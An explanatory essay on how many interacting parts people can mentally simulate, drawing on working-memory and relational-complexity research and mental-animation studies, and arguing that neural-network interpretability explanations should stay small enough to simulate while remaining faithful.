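# How many interacting parts people can simulate in their heads, and what this means for explaining neural networks

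## What it means to simulate an explanation

Mental simulation is working out what a system will do by stepping through its states in one's head. Engineers do this with machines, and programmers do it with code. People who study neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, hope to do it with explanations of how a network produces its output. People can simulate small mechanisms well but lose track of larger ones, and the point at which they lose track matters to anyone writing an explanation.

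Suppose a machine has three parts: a crank, a clutch and a wheel. The wheel turns the same way as the crank while the clutch is engaged, and stands still while the clutch is released. People can work out in their heads that if someone turns the crank clockwise with the clutch engaged, the wheel turns clockwise, and that if they then release the clutch, the wheel stops.

Now add a lever. With the lever up, the machine works as before; with the lever down, the wheel turns the opposite way to the crank. Add a ratchet that stops the wheel from turning anticlockwise, and a pin that holds the ratchet clear of the wheel while the pin is in. Then add a load on the wheel, and a spring that releases the clutch whenever the load is heavy, except while the lever is down. The machine now has eight parts. Suppose the crank is turning clockwise, the load is heavy, the lever is down and the pin is in, so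 the wheel is turning anticlockwise. What happens when someone lifts the lever?

The wheel stops, because the spring releases the clutch when the lever is up and the load is heavy. The tempting wrong answer is that it reverses. Each sentence in the description is easy to follow, but most readers will have reread the description at least once. With a few more parts of the same sort, probably nobody could work out the answer without pen and paper.

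Each of the eight parts is a component, meaning a part of a system that an explanation treats as one unit. Whoever writes the explanation decides how finely to divide the system (a mechanic might count the ratchet and its pin as one component). The difficulty comes from interactions, which are cases where the effect of one component depends on the state of another. For example, what the crank does to the wheel depends on the clutch, and what the lever does depends on the load.

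Parts can be connected without interacting in this sense. In a row of meshed gears, each gear reverses the next one whatever the rest are doing. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reports that people given problems of this kind by Schwartz and Black first imagined one gear turning after another. Then they noticed that any two meshed gears turn in opposite directions, and switched to using that rule. With this rule, a row of fifty gears is hardly more difficult than a row of five, because the answer depends only on whether a gear's position is odd or even. The number of parts alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a mechanism is to simulate mentally.

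### Holding a mechanism in mind

The gear problem also shows how mental simulation differs from reasoning by rule. A person who simulates keeps something like a layout of the gears in mind and imagines them turning, while a person who uses the rule could apply it from a written sentence without picturing any gears. According to Hegarty, Schwartz and Black proposed that people simulate when they have no rule for the case or when their rule is too narrow. Most people are in that position when they meet an unfamiliar mechanism.

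Simulation takes place in working memory, which holds and changes a small amount of information during a task. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives the usual account, in which the contents last some 15 to 20 seconds unless rehearsed, and estimates of capacity have fallen from about seven chunks to about four. In Baddeley and Hitch's model, one part of the system holds sounds, another holds visual information, and a "central executive" directs the processing of both. Psychologists still disagree about the nature of the limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two views. In one, memory has a fixed number of slots, and whatever does not fit is lost. In the other, all items share one resource, so each added item makes the others less precise.

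On either view, the reader has to process information as well as remember it. Hegarty, in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, stresses that storing and processing information compete for the same resources, so a person may be able to picture a complex image but lose part of it when trying to transform it. With the eight-part machine, the reader has to remember where the pin is while working out what the spring does.

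A chunk is several items that a person has learned to hold as one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse recalled about as many well-learned word pairs as single words. Chunks can also contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of writing, where strokes form letters, letters form words, and words form phrases. A clockmaker who has handled hundreds of ratchets probably holds the ratchet and its pin in mind as one item, which leaves more room for the spring.

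### Neural networks and their parts

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. The steps come in layers, and each layer works on the numbers that earlier layers produced. Within a layer, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to compute a single number, its activation. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them little by little over a vast number of examples. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that, as a result, the developers of the Claude models do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

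Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Some have functions that a person can name. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which Clark and colleagues analyzed BERT, an early language model. They found heads that link verbs to their direct objects and others that link nouns to their determiners (words like "the"), with over 75% accuracy on such relations.

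Single neurons are more awkward to use as components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French. A direction is a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. Researchers now often use features as the components of their explanations, although *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that there is no unique way to split a network's activity into them. Two careful researchers could therefore identify different features in the same network.

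A list of features shows what information is present in a network, but not how the network combines it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as the reason for studying circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that carries out one behaviour. A well-known example needs only two attention heads. Suppose "Ada Byron" appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" has just appeared again. The first head has already tagged each word with the word before it, so "Byron" carries the tag "Ada". The second head finds "Byron" by matching its tag to the current word, and raises the probability that "Byron" comes next. Most people can simulate this circuit mentally. They can also work out that the copying would fail without the first head, because the second head would have no tags to match.

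An explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by their internal workings, is usually a list of components, what each one does, and how they connect. Attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output, have the same form.

### Simulatability, faithfulness and the feeling of having understood

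In machine learning, the idea that a person should be able to run such an explanation is called simulatability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used the term for the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can contemplate the whole model at once. By this standard, a person given the input and the model's parameters should be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in "reasonable" time.

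Lipton noticed that this can mean either following a single prediction or grasping the whole model. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree with ten levels of questions contains 1,023 of them, but any one case passes through only ten, so a person could follow each prediction without grasping the tree as a whole. Lipton also concluded that a long enough list of rules, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though some people regard these simpler kinds of model as inherently understandable. He distinguished simulatability from decomposability, which means that each part of the model has its own intuitive explanation. The eight-part machine is fully decomposable, but the question about the lever was still not easy.

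Lipton left "reasonable" open and conceded that it is subjective. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed tasks with measurable results. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested, as hypotheses to test, properties of an explanation that might affect the results, including the number of "cognitive chunks" (its basic units) and whether those units interact.

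Later researchers adapted the second task. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict the model's output on edited inputs, which is easier to run on a large scale than asking them to invent the edits. Simulatability has since come to mean the measured degree to which an explanation lets someone predict a model's output. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compute the benefit as a difference:

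$$\Delta\text{Accuracy} = \text{Accuracy}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{Accuracy}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

The subtraction matters because a good guesser may be able to predict the network's outputs without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people. Given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, the language models predicted more than 70% of the network's outputs on several datasets. The network had got half of the test items wrong, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%.

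Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats it as a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the model and will differ from it on some inputs.

The full list of a network's weights and the order of its calculations is as faithful as an explanation can be, because it leaves nothing out, but people can't use it to simulate the network in their heads. According to Anthropic, a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. At one per second, without sleep, a person would need almost 32 years to do one billion.

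An explanation can also be easy to simulate but false. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans, and we are told that it approves anyone who earns more than a certain amount. Anyone can apply that rule in their head, and it predicts nearly every decision. But the network actually computes its answer from the applicant's postcode, and the rule works only because people with high incomes mostly live in the same few districts. If a well-paid applicant moves to a poorer district, the rule still predicts approval, but the network turns them down. Lipton's warning about plausible but misleading explanations drew on a human parallel, admissions decisions that officials credit to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" but that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

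Unfaithful explanations can therefore score well on simulatability. Hong and Roth tested the explanations that language models give of their own answers, which earlier work had found to be unreliable guides to how the models reach those answers. The explanations still raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 30 percentage points on average and of a stronger one by about 15, and they helped human participants too. Hong and Roth follow earlier work in suggesting that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness. That seems wrong, or at least it needs the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Simple machines are counterexamples to this assumption. A row of three gears and a belt around two wheels work differently, but both turn the last wheel in the same direction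 as the first.

People can feel they have understood an explanation when they haven't. A reader who answered that the wheel would reverse may have felt quite sure of it. Hong and Roth asked participants to guess the model's answer and, separately, to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, so their data can show which people were sure but wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a test that asks people which of two explanations they find better, but it may measure little more than the feeling of having understood. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is, and consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on such an explanation when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

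### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for small explanations has five premises.

1. To understand a mechanism, a person must be able to work out what follows when a part of it changes.
2. People can do this for only a few interacting parts at a time.
3. Ways of extending the limit, such as learning chunks or taking notes, depend on the structure of the system.
4. Beyond the limit, more explanation gives no more insight.
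5. Explanations of neural networks often exceed the limit.

The conclusion is that researchers should design their explanations to stay within the limit.

Premise 1 sets a stricter requirement than the standard tests, which vary the input. It concerns changes to the parts themselves, such as removing the first head from the copying circuit. The row of fifty gears doesn't contradict Premise 2, which is about interacting parts. Premise 3 is needed because the limit would be little more than a nuisance if chunks and notes worked equally well on every system. Premise 4 is the boldest of the five, since it would be false if people regularly gained insight from explanations too large for them to simulate. Premise 5 describes the explanations researchers publish now, so better methods could make it false.

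The conclusion also contains a "should", which no fact about memory can establish. It assumes that the aim is for a person to understand the network, and someone might reply that no person needs to if software can check the explanation instead. Staying within the limit is also not enough. The income rule for the bank's loans is about as small as an explanation can get, so a design that aims for small explanations must also require them to be faithful.

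## How many variables people can relate at once

Premise 2 is about a limit on how many variables a person can relate at once. To work out that the spring releases the clutch, for example, someone has to use the lever and the load together. The numbers people usually give for this limit, seven and four, come from studies of how many separate items a person can tell apart or remember. That is a different ability, because someone can hold the seven digits of a phone number in mind without relating any digit to another.

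Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, draw the same distinction with mental arithmetic. A person adding 79 and 86 has to remember a partial result until they need it. Adding the 9 and the 6 is different because the two digits together determine the answer.

### Miller's seven and Cowan's four

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, discussed two different kinds of experiment. In one, a person is given a single stimulus, such as a tone, and has to say which member of a known set it is. When Pollack tested listeners with tones, they never confused two or three tones and seldom confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Spreading the tones over a wider range of frequencies hardly helped. People who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another can't identify all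 ten when they are combined.

Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives. Performance levelled off at about 2.5 bits for pitch, or roughly six tones, and at 1.9 bits for the saltiness of a solution, or about four concentrations. People did best at judging where a point lay along a line, and could tell apart 10 to 15 positions. The average over all the experiments was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

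This version of seven is therefore the number of values of one variable that a person can tell apart. It doesn't measure how many variables they can relate. Pollack and Ficks varied tones in six ways at once, and their listeners could identify about 150 categories. But the listeners rated each property separately and never had to combine them.

The other kind of experiment measures the span of immediate memory, which is the length of the longest list someone can repeat straight back. For digits, it is about seven. Miller noticed that both kinds of experiment gave a limit of about seven, but suspected that this was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

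In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit on short-term memory is three to five chunks. Cowan suggested that this limit applies to the focus of attention, while other stores can briefly keep information without attention. Broadbent had similarly suggested in 1975 that seven might be the combined output of two systems that each hold three or four items. Cowan's four is a better estimate than Miller's seven of how many chunks people can hold in mind, but it doesn't measure how many they can relate.

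### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring the difficulty of an inference by its relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together to make it. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money we have, the relation is binary, between money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when we have plenty of money than when we have little, the relation is ternary. If hunger also makes us extravagant, except when we are really poor, the relation is quaternary, between money, importance, hunger and restaurant.

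A task's relational complexity depends only on its hardest step, so a long task can still have low complexity. Counting the peas in a box, for example, takes many steps, but none of them is difficult.

So people can manage a problem with many variables if they can split it into small steps. According to Halford and colleagues, this is possible when the relation can be taken apart and put back together without changing. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve three variables (person, game and place), but we can store them as two lists, one of who played what and one of where each game took place. Matching the lists by game gives back exactly the three original facts, so nobody needs to consider all three variables at once.

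Now add that Mark also played soccer at the school. The second list must now give both places for soccer, so matching up the lists tells us that John played soccer at the school, which is not among the four facts we started with. Splitting the facts by person or by place produces the same kind of error, so this relation is irreducibly ternary.

The question about the lever in the eight-part machine does split. One step relates three variables (the lever, the load and the clutch), the next relates two (the clutch and the wheel), and the crank and the pin drop out altogether. The question is hard anyway, because readers have to find those steps for themselves, and until they know which variables matter they have to keep all of them in play. Halford and colleagues make a similar point about a puzzle from Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Everyone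 knows the days of the week, but people feel the strain most when they are planning how to begin. (The answer is Wednesday.)

An experiment with young children supports this way of measuring difficulty. Andrews and Halford gave the children rules for stacking coloured blocks, such as red above green and green above blue. The children found it easier to build a correct tower than to predict which of two blocks would be higher. They could build the tower by applying one rule at a time, but had to combine two rules to make a prediction. Once the experimenters accounted for how many rules each decision required, they found no significant difference in difficulty between building and predicting.

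The case for a limit of four was weaker in 1998. Halford and colleagues reviewed memory studies that pointed to about four chunks. They argued that chunks are like variables, since both are independent units of information of any size, and concluded that people can process roughly one quaternary relation (a relation among four variables) at a time. They called this a soft limit. They had been careful to separate holding items in memory from relating them, but here they used a limit on holding to infer, by analogy, a limit on relating. They also reported a survey that asked 30 academic staff and graduate students, all used to interpreting statistical interactions, for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten answered two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way. People's judgments of their own abilities can't settle the question, so it needed an experiment.

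### The bar-graph experiment

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment on n-way interactions. In an n-way interaction, n variables jointly affect an outcome, so that the effect of each depends on all the others. The participants were again 30 academics, staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science with experience of this sort of data. Each saw bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics and had to complete a partial description to match the graphs.

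One topic was cakes. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. A three-way interaction might add that this difference is larger when the cakes are iced. A four-way interaction might add that the effect of the icing is larger at one time of year than at another. Halford said in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that the four-way problems required people to represent relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars.

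The experimenters chose interactions because they are hard to split into smaller problems. In the four-way problem, the effect of the icing depends on the season, the flavour and the freshness, so participants had to consider all four together. The data were also invented, so participants could not rely on chunks they had already learned.

The experimenters also tried to make sure that the harder problems didn't simply involve more reading. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction takes eight bars, the same number as two separate two-way interactions. They compared these two kinds of problem, with about the same amount of text in each, and likewise compared four-way interactions with pairs of three-way interactions. Because the number of bars was the same, a participant who did worse on the four-way problem was having trouble with how the variables interacted.

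Participants were slower and significantly less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way problems. On five-way problems they did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, their confidence also fell, and after the harder problems they made remarks such as "I kept losing information". Another said that everything fell apart and they had to go back.

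Halford and his co-authors concluded that a structure defined on four variables is at the limit of human processing. This differs slightly from the limit in the 1998 paper, which counted the outcome as a variable, so that a three-way interaction was a quaternary relation, with four variables, and a four-way interaction would have had five. The later paper counts a four-way interaction as four variables, so a limit of "four" is ambiguous unless the counting method is given. For explaining a mechanism, it is more useful to count the inputs that jointly affect an outcome. By that count, experts did noticeably worse with four than with three, and could not manage five.

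People who go over the limit don't always stop and say so. Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving something out, and so make the wrong decision. The 1998 paper compares this to analysing a three-factor experiment two factors at a time, which would get most of the results right and miss only the three-way interaction. Readers of an explanation could do the same, and their errors would be hard to notice because most of their predictions would be correct. The participants in the 2005 study knew they were struggling, but they were experts answering questions that forced them to consider every variable.

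### Why interactions grow faster than variables

Adding one variable to a problem can add many interactions. *More On Factorial Designs*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, starts with the smallest case, an experiment with two variables that each have two values. This experiment has two main effects (the effect of each variable averaged over the values of the other) and one interaction. Each of the three can be present or absent, so there are eight possible patterns of results.

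With three inputs, each coded as +1 or −1, we can write any outcome $y$ as

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3 + b_{12}x_1x_2 + b_{13}x_1x_3 + b_{23}x_2x_3 + b_{123}x_1x_2x_3$$

The constant $b_0$ is the average outcome. The next three terms are main effects. The last four are interactions because each multiplies inputs together. There are eight numbers to find because there are eight combinations of inputs, and in general the outcome for each could be anything. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ combinations, so there are $2^n - 1$ effects besides the constant. Of these, $n$ are main effects and the rest are interactions.

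| Two-valued inputs | Combinations | Effects besides the constant | Interactions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 26 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 247 |

Going from three inputs to five adds two main effects and 22 interactions. Each interaction also gets harder to read as it involves more variables. A two-way interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four bars of a graph. Each further variable doubles the number of bars, so a five-way interaction involves 32.

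Many systems have far fewer interactions than the maximum. Five switches that each add a fixed amount to the brightness of a room have none. But a system with a short description can still have many. The eight-part machine has five settings: the direction of the crank, the clutch, the lever, the pin and the load. If we code the wheel's motion as +1 for clockwise, 0 for still and −1 for anticlockwise, the resulting equation contains all 31 effects.

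That would be hopeless for anyone who had to learn the machine as a list of effects. It is much easier for someone who knows how the machine is built, because they can answer the question about the lever in two steps by reasoning through the clutch. So the count in the table is the worst case, when people have the inputs and the outcome but no intermediate parts to reason through. The bar graphs were designed to put participants in that position.

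### What the limit is a limit of

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a fixed working memory capacity. *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues) compares three explanations for why people can hold so little. The contents of working memory might decay, interfere with one another, or draw on a limited resource, either fixed slots or a shared pool. The paper rejects decay, at least for verbal material. It concludes that a limited resource remains possible but has difficulty explaining several findings, and that interference fits the findings best, though it also has problems.

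Memory may use both slots and shared resources. MIT News describes a study in which monkeys did much worse when they had to remember three objects on the same side of their view, even if the other side was empty. The researchers concluded that the two halves of the brain act as separate slots, and that the objects within each half share a pool of resources.

If interference is the right explanation, the limit doesn't come from having four fixed slots in memory, and it depends on what the items are as well as how many there are. An explanation with four very similar components might be harder to follow than one with five distinct ones. The bar-graph results are consistent with both theories, because a drop in performance at four variables and chance performance at five could reflect either a sudden failure or a steep but continuous decline.

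Other psychologists think "capacity" is the wrong word. Taatgen, in *Dispelling the magic*, replied to Cowan that a theory of memory should explain limited capacity rather than use it as an explanation. Rensink, in *Four-sight in Hindsight*, pointed out that experiments on noticing changes in a scene give an estimate of four items when people detect a change, but only one when they detect that nothing has changed.

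Kleinsorge (2021), in *Cognitive Capacity, Representation, and Instruction*, attributes the limits to how people represent a task. His best example is task switching. With two tasks, people switch more efficiently when a cue announces the next task than when they only know the order in advance, which looks like a limit on how well they can prepare. With four tasks, the difference disappears. A fixed limit in the person should impair switching at least as much with four tasks as with two, so Kleinsorge suggests that people represent the set of four more richly.

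Macken, Taylor and Jones (2015), in *Limitless capacity*, go further and reject the idea of limited capacity. A psychologist who says that someone can hold four items in mind must first decide what counts as an item. A newly learned word might be one item, several syllables or even more speech sounds, and Macken, Taylor and Jones see no principled way to choose among these. They explain performance by the task, the material and the person's skills.

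The problem of units affects relational complexity too, as the two ways of counting a four-way interaction show. But much of the criticism is compatible with what Halford and colleagues proposed. They defined a task's complexity by the least demanding strategy available to people, and said that any measure must be specific to the process a person uses. In 2005, the experimenters worded their sentences to encourage every participant to treat a difference between two bars as a single unit, hoping to keep the representation fixed while they varied the number of variables.

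Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue in *No Coincidence, George* that Miller was wrong to attribute the similarity between his limits to chance. In their model, people understand a new situation by quickly combining variables they already know, such as colour and position, but can hold only a few of these temporary combinations at a time. The work is a preprint, and a model that reproduces known limits doesn't prove where they come from. If the model is right, we should expect small limits outside the laboratory too, whenever people face an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar parts, as they do when reading about a new mechanism.

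The best evidence for a limit of four variables comes from only one experiment, with 30 people and one kind of problem. The problem used bar graphs, which take their own skill to read. People who know line graphs can recognise an interaction from crossing lines, but with bars they have to connect the tops in their heads. In *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, Peebles and Ali (2015) found that the format affects experts and novices differently when they read graphs of two-way interactions. Since the 2005 participants had experience with such data and the numbers of bars matched, the format is unlikely to explain the whole drop from three to four, but it may well have changed the point at which people failed. The 1998 survey gave a similar answer, but it came from the same research group and also asked about statistical interactions.

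### What survives of the number four

Four is still a reasonable estimate of the most interacting inputs a trained person can relate in one step, when the material is unfamiliar and the step can't be broken into smaller ones. The participants were academics who interpreted interactions as part of their work, so most readers would probably struggle with fewer, and three is a safer number to plan for. The limit surely varies with the person and the material, so both numbers are approximate.

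The number limits how many components a reader can relate at a time, not how many an explanation can have. An explanation with twenty components may be easy to follow if each step involves two or three of them, while one with five may be impossible to follow if all five interact and there are no intermediate steps between them and the outcome. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on the words "at a time". To apply it to a particular explanation, we would need to find the step that relates the most variables and check whether a reader could break it into smaller ones.

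## How people run a mechanism in their heads

Unlike the bar graphs, a mechanism has intermediate parts, and people can work through them to figure out what the last part does. Mary Hegarty, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has studied how people do this with drawings of pulleys.

### One pulley after another

In experiments published in 1992, Hegarty found that people take longer to work out which way the last pulley in a system turns than which way the first one does. All the parts of a real pulley system move at once when someone pulls the rope. If people imagined the system as a single moving picture, they could see which way any pulley was turning equally quickly.

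In *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, Hegarty and Sims (1994) gave 33 students a true-or-false version of the task. Each student saw a drawing of a three-pulley system with a sentence above it, such as "The upper left pulley turns counterclockwise", and decided whether it would be true when someone pulled the free end of the rope. Other sentences described only how the parts fitted together, such as "The lower pulley is attached to the weight".

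For one of the two pulley systems in the experiment, students took an average of 7.1 seconds to judge the motion of a part near the start of the causal chain, 8.7 seconds for a part in the middle and 11.1 seconds for a part near the end. They took about five seconds to judge sentences about how the parts fitted together, wherever the part was, so reading the sentence and finding the right pulley can't explain the extra time.

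Hegarty and Sims then tracked the eyes of another 20 students. The students looked mostly at the part in the question and the parts before it, and they spent longer on the earlier parts when the question was about a part further along the chain. They spent less than 7% of their time on the drawing looking at later parts. Those glances might mean that the students sometimes reasoned backwards from the end of the chain, but they could also come from getting to know the drawing or from errors in the eye tracker.

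People seem to imagine the parts moving one at a time, starting with the rope and using the motion of each part to work out the motion of the next.

Some people are much better at this than others. Hegarty and Sims compared students with high and low scores on a paper-folding test, which measures how well someone can imagine a series of changes to an object. Low scorers got 2% of the questions wrong for parts at the start of the chain, 8% in the middle and 42% at the end, which is little better than the 50% expected from guessing. High scorers made few errors anywhere. Yet the two groups took about the same time and looked at the same parts of the drawing, so the low scorers were probably using the same method less accurately.

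Hegarty and Sims suggested that the low scorers either got particular links in the chain wrong or lost track of their earlier results. If every link had the same small risk of error, errors should build up steadily, and the jump from 8% to 42% looks too steep for that. In the other pulley system, errors rose more gradually, from 2% to 22% to 31%. But people also had trouble understanding that system's middle pulley even in a still drawing, so neither set of figures shows which explanation is right.

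### Dots, letters and pulleys

If animating a mechanism takes up a particular part of working memory, it should interfere with anything else people are keeping there. Sims and Hegarty (1997) tested this with 40 students in *Mental animation in the visuospatial sketchpad*. Half the students memorised the positions of three dots in a grid, and the other half memorised six letters. While remembering these, they judged whether an arrow showed the correct motion of a pulley. They then answered a question about the dots or letters.

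Both groups got the memory question wrong about 4% of the time when there was no pulley problem in between. With a pulley problem, the error rate rose by about 12 percentage points for the group remembering dots, but only 3.5 points for the group remembering letters.

The dots might just be easier to forget, so Sims and Hegarty gave another 40 students the same memory tasks and compared the pulleys with a verbal reasoning task that took about as long. In the verbal task, students read a sentence such as "A precedes B" and judged whether it correctly described a pair of letters. The pulley task interfered more with memory for the dots, and the verbal task interfered more with memory for the letters. So mentally animating a pulley system seems to draw mainly on the part of working memory that holds visual and spatial information.

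The evidence for interference in the other direction is weaker. In the first experiment, students holding dots in mind also did worse on the pulleys than those holding letters, but the second experiment didn't replicate this. Sims and Hegarty thought the students in the second experiment had put more effort into the pulleys and less into remembering the dots, since they made fewer errors on the pulleys and more on the dots than the students in the first.

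In the second experiment, people forgot the most dots when answering questions about the middle pulley, not the last one. This doesn't fit a simple picture in which each further part adds to the load. Sims and Hegarty tentatively suggested that the middle pulley takes more memory because it has more connections to other parts, which would fit the idea that interactions are what make a mechanism hard to simulate. But they also pointed out that the questions about the middle pulley may have come with harder dot patterns.

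### A program that runs out of memory

Hegarty also wrote a computer model of how people mentally animate a simple system with two pulleys. The program divides the system into eight elements: five strands of rope, two pulleys and a weight. Its starting input is that someone is pulling the first strand down. In one cycle it reads an element into memory, along with what that element touches, and in the next it uses a neighbour's motion to work out how the element moves. Sometimes it reads in a strand and a pulley together. With unlimited memory, it takes 12 cycles to get from the first strand to the weight.

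To limit the program's memory, Hegarty gave each element an activation between 0 and 1 and capped the total. The program can use an element only if its activation is at least 0.5. With a cap of 4, the program still reaches the weight, but with a cap of 3, it halts after working out the motion of the fourth strand in cycle 8.

The reason is easiest to see if we assume that the elements in memory share the available activation equally:

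| Cycles | Elements read in | Elements in memory | Share of each, cap of 3 | Share of each, cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Strand 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3–4 | Strand 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5–6 | Strand 3, pulley 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 7–8 | Strand 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9–10 | Strand 5, pulley 2 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 11–12 | Weight | 8 | not reached | 0.50 |

After cycle 8, the program has to read in two more elements, bringing the total to seven. With a cap of 3, each would have 3/7, or about 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 required for the program to use an element. With a cap of 4, each has 4/7, or about 0.57, and when the weight brings the total to eight, each still has exactly 0.5.

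Equal sharing is a simplification. In Hegarty's figures for the cap of 4, newer elements have more activation than older ones. In cycle 9, for example, the two newest have 0.66 each and the other five have 0.53. These figures fit a rule in which each new element starts at full activation and the program then scales all the activations down to fit under the cap. If the same rule applied with a cap of 3, the fourth strand would drop to 0.45 just when the program needed it to work out what the second pulley does.

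By the end of the run with a cap of 4, the first five elements have dropped to 0.43, which is too low to use, but the program no longer needs them. Hegarty therefore added three rules that delete an element once the program has worked out its motion and the element no longer touches anything still to be animated. With these rules, the program reaches the weight even with a cap of 3, because when the fifth strand and the second pulley come in, the only other element it has to keep is the fourth strand.

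People who are good at mentally animating mechanisms might therefore have more spatial memory, or they might be better at discarding information they no longer need. Hegarty thinks both matter. Some people also write their results on the diagram so they don't have to remember them.

Since an element needs only 0.5 to be usable, a cap of 3 leaves room for six usable elements and a cap of 4 for eight, which happens to be the number in this system. The caps are therefore not equivalent to the limits in the previous section, even though the numbers look similar. A different threshold would have given different caps, so we can't use the model to infer how many parts people can hold in mind. But it does show that a shortage of memory could by itself produce the pattern that Hegarty and Sims found in the low scorers, who took no longer than the others but made mistakes near the end of the chain.

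### One ball at a time

Pulleys are a poor test of whether people could imagine two parts moving at once if they had to. Each part moves the next, so people have a good reason to imagine them in turn. They don't have that reason with two balls that bounce separately, because neither ball moves the other.

In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) showed people an animation of a bouncing ball that vanished partway through. The participants had to imagine the rest of its motion and indicate when it would have hit the ground. Their answers were close to correct with one ball but much less accurate with two balls bouncing at different rhythms.

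Balaban and Ullman compared people's answers with two computer models. The parallel model moves both balls at once, while the serial model moves only one at a time. Suppose each ball would land one second after it vanished. Someone who could imagine both moving at once would time both landings correctly, but someone who had to hold one ball still while moving the other would be late on at least one. The serial model fitted people's answers better.

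Most of the nine experiments tested other possible reasons why people do badly with two balls. One showed that the need to give two responses wasn't the cause. In two others, the problem remained when the balls passed behind something instead of vanishing and when the physics was extremely simple. People did somewhat better when the balls moved in tandem, which let them treat the two almost as one object, but the problem didn't go away.

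People might also have been saving effort, since moving two balls at once is presumably more work. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) reports that Balaban and Ullman offered participants money for correct answers, but this seemed to make no difference.

The two researchers had expected a limit of three or four. Ullman told the Gazette that imagination doesn't feel limited, and that with his eyes closed he can see a whole tower of blocks falling. If most people share this impression, they will tend to overestimate how much of a mechanism they are simulating.

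Balaban and Ullman registered their plans in advance and ran nine experiments with 313 participants in total, an average of about 35 per experiment. They conclude only that the limit is "likely" a single object. An earlier conference abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* was more cautious, describing imagined tracking as serial "at least under certain conditions". The task also demands precise timing, so people may be able to move two imagined objects at once when they only need to know roughly where each one goes. However, the pulley problems required only a direction, and people still seem to have taken the parts in turn.

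People can follow more objects when they can see them. In a follow-up experiment, participants did much better when the two balls stayed visible until they landed. The usual test of how many moving objects people can follow is Pylyshyn and Storm's multiple-object tracking task. Several identical objects appear on a screen, a cue briefly marks some of them as targets, and then all of them move around. The observer then has to say which ones were the targets. According to *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking*, people can track about three to five objects. Holcombe (2023), in *Attending to Moving Objects*, adds that the number depends on the display, and that the left and right halves of the visual field have separate limits.

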